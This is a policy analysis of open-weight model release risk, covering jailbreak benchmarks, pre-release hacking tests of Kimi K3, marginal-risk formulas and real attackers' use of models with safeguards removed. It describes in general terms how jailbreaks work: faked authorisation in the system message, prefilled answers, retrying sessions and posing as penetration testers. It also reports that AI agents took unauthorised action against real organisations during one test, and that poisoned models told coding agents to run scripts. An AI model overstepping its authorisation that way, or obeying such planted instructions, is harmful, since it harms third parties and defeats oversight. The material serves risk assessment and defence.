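Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for both refusals and ordinary abilities. In the table, a higher StrongREJECT score means a safer model, the reverse of the scale used earlier. FORTRESS is another safety test, and Terminal-Bench measures how well a model does programming tasks.

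| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial requests | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 63.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.7% | 77.6% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8% | 65.6% | 71.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 84.6% |

All nine models in the company's full comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT. Claude Fable 5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra got the same score, although one is much better at programming. FORTRESS separates the models far more clearly, so developers can still learn something about refusals from a harder test.

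Thinking Machines also found that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were framed as role-play or worded indirectly. It released the weights despite this weakness to jailbreaks, and advised companies that build on the model to add their own filters.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies published a joint assessment on 23 July, while Moonshot could still have held the weights back. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covers only the model's hacking ability. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

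The ExploitBench test measures how far a model can get in turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for intermediate stages, so it can get a substantial score without completing an attack.

The other test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model initial access to the network. The table combines their results with the ExploitBench average that The Decoder reported for leading American models.

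| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models, and comparing step numbers understates the gap. TechInformed notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the work. On ExploitBench, the most serious result is running the model's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

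However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A real network would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and was built with a route for the attacker to follow. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

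Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, so a jailbreak score would have added almost nothing to the capability results for these tasks. A score from a general set of harmful requests could even have made the model look safer than it was. The published weights refused most unsafe requests in Agarwal's audit, which gives no indication that the model would carry out a 32-step network attack.

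If Kimi K3 had refused every hacking task, the testers could not have seen how capable it was, because they didn't have the weights and so couldn't have removed the refusals themselves. Users could have removed them soon afterward, when the weights were released. The testers avoided this problem with the closed American models by running them with their system-level safeguards switched off. A government that wants a useful test before release therefore needs the developer to supply a version that doesn't refuse.

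The assessment fell short of a full worst-case test because nobody trained Kimi K3 to be better at hacking. It was also preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to some of their usual tests, and they based the model's overall hacking rating on ExploitBench alone.

Moonshot took a different approach with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability and planned to publish its weights. The following month, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model answered 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under a simple jailbreak. If Moonshot did remove hacking ability from the weights, the model should remain worse at hacking even when it no longer refuses.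 A jailbreak score can't confirm that, so testers would have to fine-tune a copy for hacking and see whether the ability came back.

### How much a low result proves

A worst-case test can show that a model is dangerous more easily than it can show that a model is safe. Let $C(m)$ be the capability that someone gets from a model by method $m$, let $T$ be the methods the testers tried, and let $A$ be all the methods open to attackers, including those in $T$. Then, apart from random error,

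$$\max_{m\in T}C(m)\;\le\;\max_{m\in A}C(m).$$

If the testers find a dangerous capability, an attacker could get it too, but an attacker with better methods might also find one that the testers missed. OpenAI acknowledges this in its model card, where it describes its hacking results as probable lower bounds.

The size of the difference depends on the attacker. Few criminals could match OpenAI's training software or its budget, so the study probably overestimates what most of them could achieve. A state's hacking unit might do better than Wallace and colleagues, who had no training examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and used fairly basic tools. They also suggest that an attacker might restore knowledge by training the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. Their one comparison on this point suggests the gains would not come easily, since gpt-oss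 did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on roughly twice as much biology text.

AISI likewise says its tests probably underestimate open models' maximum hacking ability slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to each model.

Attackers also keep improving their tools after a release, so the test result can become outdated. This is a particular concern for gpt-oss, since its hacking failures came largely from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Better software around the model might correct some of those weaknesses without any change to the weights. A developer should therefore want a result well below the level it considers dangerous.

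The cost depends heavily on which part of the test a developer runs. AISI estimated that one attempt at the 32-step network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so ten attempts would cost about $460 or $12. Imitating an attacker who spends millions of dollars would cost far more. Large models also need expensive hardware. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of GPU memory even in compressed form, and Dombrowski and colleagues could apply only one of their two methods for removing safeguards to the largest Llama model.

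Testing can also be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet.

A developer with little money could first test a copy of the model with its refusals removed and with access to good tools, and pay for specialised training only if the result came close to the developer's limit. In OpenAI's biology tests, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and letting the model search the web. The cheaper test might therefore detect much of the danger in biology, though one study of one model is not enough evidence to rely on that.

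## What a release adds to existing risk

A worst-case capability test measures what people could do with a stripped copy of a model. It doesn't show how much worse off anyone would be if the developer published the weights, because attackers may already have something just as good. If a newspaper has printed the murderer's name in its review of the detective novel, the bookshop gives little away by publishing its assistant. Researchers call the risk that a release adds to what people could already do its marginal risk. It is a difference:

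$$\Delta R=R_{\text{with release}}-R_{\text{without release}}.$$

Much of the disagreement about marginal risk comes from different ideas of what attackers would use if the developer kept the weights private.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk the critical question about open models and noted that there was little evidence on it. A few months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure. Scam emails make a simple example:

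1. **Identify the threat.** Name the harm, how attackers would use the model to cause it, and what resources they have. A lone fraudster is a different threat from a government.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Fraudsters already send convincing emails without open models.
3. **List the existing defences.** Email providers already filter out suspicious messages.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** A filter may catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes good scam emails won't necessarily lead to more fraud.
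5. **Consider how easily people could defend against anything new.** Providers might improve their filters, perhaps with help from the same model.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions**, such as how quickly models will become cheaper or more capable.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six hadn't shown that open models increased the risk, though this didn't mean they were wrong.

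They then worked through two cases themselves. Open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. The added risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had already caused documented harm, they let non-experts depict a specific person, and some ran on a phone. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of harm.

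The finding on vulnerabilities dates from early 2024 and depends on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks without help, so the finding shouldn't be applied to current models without a new analysis.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, adopted the idea of marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. The report recommended that the government monitor these models for growing risks but not restrict them at that point.

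An estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't compare the benefits of a release with its risks, include what people lose if a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline for measuring added risk is what attackers would have without the release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people try to cause some harm. Two would succeed using web search, four using the best existing open model, ten using a new open model with its safeguards removed, and twelve using a leading closed model that answered everything. Releasing the new model would then add eight successes if the baseline is web search, six if it is the best existing open model, and none if it is the closed model.

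| What attackers already have | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Web search and existing open models | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| A closed model that answers everything | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Developers could honestly report any of these results for the same model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes baselines without modern AI from baselines that include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. Thinking Machines used the second kind when it concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

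In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also considered their competitors' models. Microsoft's framework mentions open-weight models that are already available.

A rival model belongs in the baseline only if attackers would use it. Williams and colleagues note that attackers may not know which model is most dangerous, or may find it hard to switch. If the only comparable model is obscure and needs expensive hardware, a well-known model that runs on a laptop could add considerable risk even if it is no more capable.

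The baseline can also change after the decision. If another developer would publish an equally capable model six months later, releasing one now adds about six months of risk. However, the first developer can only guess what others will do, and can't withdraw the weights if the guess is wrong.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models may push people towards foreign providers and informal channels with less oversight. As indirect evidence, it cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips in under a year, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. Neither figure shows that an attacker who couldn't get one open model would find another just as dangerous.

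### The role of closed models' safeguards

A closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b beat the other open models but not the closed o3. Releasing gpt-oss therefore improved what attackers could do on that test if o3's safeguards held, but not if they could easily jailbreak o3.

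Let $j$ be the chance that an attacker gets past a leading closed model's safeguards, and $c$ the chance of causing the harm with that model's help. An attacker who can't get past them uses the best alternative. That alternative gives a chance of success $b$ before the release and $n$ after it, when a stripped copy of the new model is available. If the new model is better than the old alternative but no better than the closed model, then

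$$R_{\text{without}}=jc+(1-j)b,\qquad R_{\text{with}}=jc+(1-j)n,$$

$$\Delta R=(1-j)(n-b).$$

In the invented example, $b$ is 4% and $n$ is 10%. The release adds 5.4 percentage points if attackers get past the closed model's safeguards 10% of the time, but only 0.6 points if they do so 90% of the time. The new model's jailbreak score doesn't appear in the formula because these attackers use a copy with the safeguards removed. For them, the jailbreak resistance of closed models matters more than that of the model being released.

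Closed models can also be jailbroken. In a November 2025 update, the International AI Safety Report (2025) reported that skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. The figure appears alongside results on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads, so the success rate for people who directly ask a model for harmful help may differ.

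Resistance also varies widely between models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested several closed models on difficult and harmful biology questions. With jailbreaks, o3 answered up to 57% correctly and GPT-5 up to 19%. More recently, Anthropic found that simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against safeguarded Claude models. If closed models become harder to jailbreak, open releases with the same capabilities will add more risk than before.

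Attackers can choose the least protected closed model that is capable enough for their purpose, so a developer shouldn't estimate the marginal risk of a release by comparing it only with the best-protected one. A single company with weak safeguards can reduce the marginal risk of other companies' releases, but only by raising the existing risk for everyone.

One successful jailbreak of a closed model is less useful than a stripped open model because a harmful project may take weeks, which gives the host time to notice and close the account. So $j$ should be the chance of getting enough help to finish the project, which may be much lower than the attack success rate for a single question.

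For some tasks, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. Kapoor and colleagues observe that looking for software vulnerabilities is not necessarily misuse, so the host of a closed model may struggle to tell attackers from defenders. If it serves both, the model's refusals offer little protection, and an open release adds less risk. A host that serves only vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, can keep more attackers out.

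The formula also assumes that attackers use one model at a time. Williams and colleagues warn that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. An open model stripped of its safeguards could therefore add risk even when attackers already have access to a stronger closed model. Developers who test the open model only by itself could miss that risk.

Some jailbreak tests are poor measures of how much risk a release adds because their tasks are too easy. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and weaker open models were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests.

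### A laboratory trial with novices

Test scores don't show whether people can do more in practice with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that resembled stages in producing a virus. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet but not language models, and the other 77 could use both.

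The trial used mid-2025 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added towards the end. All were closed models, but they ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The trial therefore compared web search with fairly unrestricted AI help, which is closer than an ordinary commercial service to what someone gets by downloading an open-weight model.

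Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The largest benefit seemed to be in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

The models may still have made a difference. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later combined the results for all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. These models probably gave these novices a modest benefit, and a very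 large one seems unlikely.

In a separate forecasting study, experts had predicted much higher completion rates for the core tasks: 27% for the AI group and 12% for the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching them. Many participants also struggled to get accurate answers, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. A high score on biology questions can therefore overestimate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab.

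The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't test people with much hands-on laboratory experience, who might get more from the same answers. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The result is also becoming dated. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the leading open-weight models of December 2026 are probably more capable than most of the models in the trial.

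### How small increases add up

Even if developers estimate every increase accurately, total risk can grow a great deal while each release looks acceptable. Suppose five releases each add 10% to the risk left by the one before. The total is then

$$1.1^5\approx1.61$$

times the original level, an increase of about 61%. A developer that allows increases of up to 25% would approve all five if it compared each model with its predecessor. If it kept the original baseline, it would stop at the third release, because $1.1^3$ is about 1.33.

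Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect and add that risk could also rise suddenly. Some companies' frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework limits this by requiring the company to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and to announce the change publicly.

Open and closed developers could also raise risk by using each other as baselines. A closed developer might relax its safeguards because an open model with its safeguards removed can already do the same things. This would increase $j$ in the formula and make the next open release look less risky. Each decision could appear to add little risk, even as attackers gained access to more capable models of both kinds.

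The blog post *marginal risk is bs* dismisses the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to a poorly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. But a correct estimate of marginal risk would include the danger from a second such laboratory. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the monthly chance of at least one pandemic is $1-0.99^2$, or 1.99%, so the second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first.

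A release adds less risk when the new model would only replace an existing one, as when a criminal needs only one capable model and already has it. This is usually not true of accidents. Williams and colleagues note that harm from bad health advice, for example, is likely to grow with the number of people who use unsafe models. Comparing a new model with existing ones may therefore be a reasonable way to estimate the added risk of deliberate misuse, but still underestimate the risk of accidents.

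Responsibility is harder to assign when several sources of danger can substitute for one another. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its marginal contribution was zero because the worker would have fallen ill without it. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable. Several developers that published equally dangerous models at the same time could make the same argument, and it would be no more convincing.

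Developers can respond to the compounding problem by limiting total risk as well as the increase from each release. Tse and colleagues recommend fixed "red lines" for outcomes such as serious biological or cyber threats, and would suspend the release of any model that crosses one, pending further evaluation. They also want developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend justifies a stricter threshold, and to repeat the relevant tests when a model's training, tools or method of release changes substantially.

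An absolute limit is harder to apply than a relative one, because catastrophes are rare and their probabilities are very uncertain. It also can't remove dangerous models that are already public, so once these have pushed total risk past the limit, withholding another model may keep the risk from rising further but won't lower it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore advises developers to prepare ways of reducing total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

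### When defenders benefit too

A release can reduce risk if it helps defenders more than attackers. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own systems, which may help them respond faster and rely less on a few closed providers. An estimate of the added risk that counts only the help to attackers will be too high.

Software security offers the clearest examples. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models extended the reach of an established tool for finding bugs. Bengio and colleagues report that Google's Big Sleep agent, which looks for unknown vulnerabilities, helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. A model that finds bugs equally well for attackers and defenders may still help one side more. Defenders can examine their own code before they publish it, while attackers often see only the finished product. But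 an attacker needs only one vulnerability that still works, and defenders have to find and fix all of them.

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and attackers can use the model in the meantime. Giving defenders access before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, can shorten this period. Early access helps less if defenders are slow to act or if the weights follow within a few weeks.

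The balance may be worse in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile vaccines and watch for outbreaks, but these measures depend on institutions as well as software. Little evidence exists on how well they work against threats that involve AI.

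Tse and colleagues conclude that a model too dangerous for a poorly prepared society could be acceptable in a well-prepared one. A developer should therefore consider society's defences, but count only those that exist or will be ready in time. People can download an open-weight model anywhere, including in places that have no DNA screening and are slow to fix their software.

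## Misusers who do not modify the model

Some people who want harmful help from a model will type their request into a website rather than get a copy with its safeguards removed. If the model refuses, they reword the request, look up a jailbreak or give up. The more harm these people could do, the more a jailbreak score matters.

### Four groups of misusers

Tse and colleagues' framework, written for Concordia AI and Z.ai, divides potential misusers into four groups by skill and resources. The table adds the route each group would probably take to get a harmful answer.

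| Group | What they can do | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run ready-made software, without changing any weights | Asking directly, then a public jailbreak or a downloaded stripped copy |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on one machine with public tools | A downloaded stripped copy, or their own edit if nobody has shared one |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune all of a model's weights and build agents around it | Their own tampering |
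| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's expertise, budget and computing power, and use private data | Their own tampering, including training for the harmful task |

Refusals work best against ordinary users who ask directly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test, but a jailbreak that was already public overcame its refusals. Struppek and colleagues also recorded how much control over the conversation each of their attacks required. The public jailbreak required only a user message. An attack that claimed special authorisation also changed the system message, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The most laborious attack also supplied the opening words of the model's answer.

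A chat website usually lets its users control only what they type, while people who run their own copy of the model control all three. The same weights can therefore be harder to jailbreak on a website than on a private machine, even if the website has no filter.

People who know how to modify a model don't always do so. Someone who can modify a small model on one machine may lack the hardware to modify the largest ones, and may find it easier to jailbreak an unmodified model through a hosting provider.

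The groups also affect one another, because professional teams can share copies with the safeguards removed with ordinary users. Tse and colleagues consider this interaction more important than any single group. They add that publishing a model's weights gives all four groups access at once, with no way to choose who gets it.

### A simple estimate of harm

Suppose a group contains $n$ people, and each could do an amount of harm $h$ with the model's help. A share $m$ of them use a stripped copy, which always answers. The rest use the original model, and $j$ is the chance that they get past its refusals. Expected harm, added up over the groups, is

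$$H=\sum n\,h\,\big[m+(1-m)\,j\big].$$

A jailbreak test is meant to estimate $j$. It does not measure $m$, which depends on how easily people can remove the model's safeguards or find a copy with the safeguards already removed.

The table uses invented numbers to show how these quantities interact. There are 1,000 casual users who could each do 1 unit of harm, and 20% of them use a stripped copy. There are also 20 skilled users who could each do 100 units, and 95% of them use a stripped copy. The expected harm is calculated for an easily jailbroken model and for one that is hard to jailbreak, then recalculated with 80% of casual users on stripped copies.

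| Casual users with a stripped copy | Jailbreak success | Harm by casual users | Harm by skilled users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 920 | 1,990 | 2,910 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 280 | 1,910 | 2,190 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 980 | 1,990 | 2,970 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 820 | 1,910 | 2,730 |

When few casual users have stripped copies, cutting $j$ from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers total harm by about 25%. Casual users account for 640 of the 720 units of harm prevented, even though skilled users cause most of the harm. If nobody could jailbreak the model, 2,100 units would remain, all caused with stripped copies. If stripped copies spread to 80% of casual users, the same cut in $j$ lowers total harm by only about 8%.

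Suppose the developer will publish a model only if its expected harm is below 2,500 units. If 20% of casual users have stripped copies, the developer would publish the model with the good jailbreak score and withhold the one with the poor score, so the score affects the decision. If 80% have them, the developer would withhold both models.

Nobody knows the real values well. Bengio and colleagues say that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited. Reports of recent cyberattacks give some idea of which models attackers use and how they get past refusals.

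### What attackers have been using

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Johnson (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let a language model carry out a series of hacking steps by itself, and were originally designed for authorised security testing. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

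The FBI had issued an alert about one of these frameworks, Artex, eleven days earlier. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reported that Artex works with open and closed models, but that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on attacker-controlled installations. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost, and lack of visible guardrails when users present the work as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Attackers who can get help this way have little reason to remove the model's safeguards.

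Some of these attackers clearly used hosted models. Amazon found groups that stole credentials for AI services, then used them to pay for models they used to search for more. Someone running a downloaded copy wouldn't need stolen credentials. The illegal resellers in the NCSC's report also sell access to models that somebody else runs.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the safeguards of older open models such as DeepSeek's are easy to overcome. At worst, he said, an attacker can start a new session and try again, which has worked well enough for many of them. He described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker picked the target and asked the model, running as an agent, to find a way in, but did not say how. Within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled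 database queries.

These reports are good evidence that some real attackers use unmodified models, but weaker evidence of how many do. Investigators can more easily study attackers who leave their tools exposed, and the security firm Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. An attacker who runs a model stripped of its safeguards on a private machine leaves less to find. The reports also cover only hacking, and people who want help with fraud or weapons may behave differently.

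Better refusals also might not have stopped these attacks, because a model can't reliably tell a criminal from a hired security tester. The developer could train the model to refuse both, but then defenders would lose a useful tool.

Automated tools may nevertheless make it more important for models to refuse casual users, by increasing the harm each user can do. The FBI says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) calls Artex one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. If such tools raised each casual user's $h$ from 1 to 5 in the first version of the example, cutting $j$ from 0.9 to 0.1 would lower total harm by about half, from 6,590 to 3,310.

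The NCSC's account suggests a smaller change. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The frameworks' advantage was that they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The NCSC also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, so $h$ depends on the victims' defences as well as on the model.

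### What people do after a refusal

In the formula, $j$ is a person's chance of eventually getting an answer. A jailbreak score often measures the chance of getting one in a single attempt, but Loui's account suggests that attackers try more than once.

Suppose that, in the first version of the example, everyone who uses the original model makes ten independent attempts. Cutting the success rate per attempt from 0.9 to 0.1 then lowers $j$ only from almost 1 to about 0.65. Total harm falls from about 3,000 to 2,686, a drop of 10% instead of 25%.

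The formula also treats $m$ as fixed, although a refusal might itself lead someone to look for a stripped copy. Let $s$ be the share of people who do this and find one after the original model has turned them away. Expected harm becomes

$$H=\sum n\,h\,\big[m+(1-m)\big(j+(1-j)\,s\big)\big].$$

Each improvement in $j$ is then worth only $1-s$ times as much as before. If half the people the model turns away find a stripped copy, cutting $j$ from 0.9 to 0.1 saves 360 units instead of 720.

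This share could be large among attackers who already have a target and software that works with any model, and much smaller among teenagers who ask for something dangerous on impulse. The Artex evidence can't be used to determine the share, because when the model accepts attackers' requests, we don't learn what they would have done if it had refused.

### How many people use stripped copies

In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. This count is a poor guide to the number of users because downloads are concentrated among a few popular models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted thousands of models with their safeguards removed. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten accounted for at least 14%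 of all downloads of these models.

Most of these downloads may not be for misuse. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a tool for removing refusals, as saying that most demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann has an interest in saying so, but Alan Woodward, a security expert who sees clear risks in giving such models away, also accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Estimating $m$ requires knowing how many misusers have a stripped copy, and download counts don't separate misusers from other users.

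People who download stripped copies from strangers also take a risk. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that in November the security firm malspark found malware in five "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. Two concealed a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer, and the other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. The five had 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November. Such cases might deter some casual users, but the downloads also suggest that people will run a stripped model from an account they know little about.

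Users can rent a model with its safeguards already removed instead of downloading one. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription service of this kind that launched in September. If such services become well known, $m$ could rise quickly among ordinary users, who would need only a credit card.

On the other hand, the formula may overstate what people can do with a stripped copy, because it assumes that every model someone might use is equally helpful. If someone can only run a small stripped copy, refusals in a large hosted model prevent more harm than the formula implies. This protection weakens as people strip the larger models too. One developer offers a version of GLM-5.3 that the developer says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

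Most attackers with a serious plan could probably get a copy of the model with the safeguards removed if they needed one, and many casual misusers probably haven't tried. It is much harder to say how large the casual group is or how quickly its members are switching to such copies.

### Jailbreaks that nobody can patch

The bookshop can stop the proofreader trick on its own website, but if it had published the weights, anyone with a downloaded copy could keep using the trick.

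Struppek and colleagues warn that a shared jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro could enable widespread misuse indefinitely. DeepSeek can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded. The public jailbreak was a fixed piece of text that worked on many different requests, so people with little skill could reuse it without understanding it.

A jailbreak score measured before release is therefore likely to become too favourable. If there is a chance $q$ each month that somebody publishes a reliable jailbreak for the model, the chance that one is public after $t$ months is

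$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

With an invented $q$ of 10%, this is 72% after one year and 92% after two. The weights don't change, but ordinary users' chance of success jumps once they can copy a working attack.

A poor jailbreak score matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't fix the weights after release. Before release, the developer can still act on the score by delaying and training the model further. A good score matters less for an open-weight model, because it shows only that the testers didn't find a way past the refusals, and the developer shouldn't count on this remaining true for the model's whole life.

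A temporary barrier can still be useful. If refusals hold for six months, fewer casual users get harmful help during that time, and defenders have time to prepare. But defenders gain little time against people who use copies with the refusals removed, which can appear within hours of a release.

Open-weight and closed models also differ less than they seem to, because developers can patch a hosted model but don't always do so. DeepSeek ran V4-Pro on its own servers but left it vulnerable to a jailbreak that was already public.

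A public jailbreak can also spread more easily than a stripped model. It may be only a few lines long, it needs no special hardware, and it works at any hosting provider that runs the original weights without an effective filter. Many ordinary users will find it easier to copy a jailbreak than to find, download and run a stripped model. The most useful figure for these users is therefore the success rate of the best public jailbreak, counting jailbreaks written for the model's predecessors. The average over many attacks can be much lower. If nineteen attacks never work and one always does, the average success rate is 5%, but anyone who knows the working attack will succeed every time.

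### What hosting providers can do

A hosting provider can block a known jailbreak without changing the weights, for example by comparing incoming requests with published attack texts. This doesn't help with copies on private machines, but it can protect everyone who uses the model through that provider. Tse and colleagues consider the main controls left after release to be identity checks and usage monitoring by distribution platforms and other downstream companies.

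If filters stopped half of all successful jailbreaks in the first version of the example, total harm with $j$ at 0.9 would fall from 2,910 to 2,505. Cutting $j$ to 0.1 would then reduce harm by another 360 units, half as much as without filters. Filters and refusals block some of the same misuse, so a model's own jailbreak score matters most where hosting providers have weak filters or none.

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 showed that not every provider adds a filter. Providers also have a reason to filter less, because a filter as strict as the one on Moonshot's own service will annoy paying customers. Misusers can compare providers and choose the least strict, so one company's filter may stop only those who don't think to look elsewhere.

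Identity checks have a similar weakness. A stolen key belongs to a real customer, so checking that customer's identity doesn't reveal who is using the key. An illegal reseller can also hide many users behind one account. Greig also reports that Amazon found a campaign using live deepfakes to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks, and hosting providers that rely on video checks could face the same trick. Providers may do better by monitoring account activity, since suddenly probing hundreds of networks looks unusual for any customer.

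Developers can make filtering easier by publishing a filter along with the weights. Tse and colleagues accept that anyone can switch the filter off, but expect it to deter unsophisticated actors, prevent some accidental misuse and give other companies something to build on. Licence conditions are less dependable because, as Tse and colleagues note, restrictions on the original model often disappear when people modify it and upload their own version.

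Sites that distribute model files can affect $m$, rather than $j$, by making stripped copies harder to find. Hugging Face forbids models meant for breaking into systems, and in early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking. According to 何, other stripped models from the same developer stayed on the site. Copies can also remain elsewhere after a site removes a model. Hugging Face had disabled all five models with malware by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available from Ollama, another distribution service, where it had 173 downloads. Copies that people had already downloaded also stayed on their computers.

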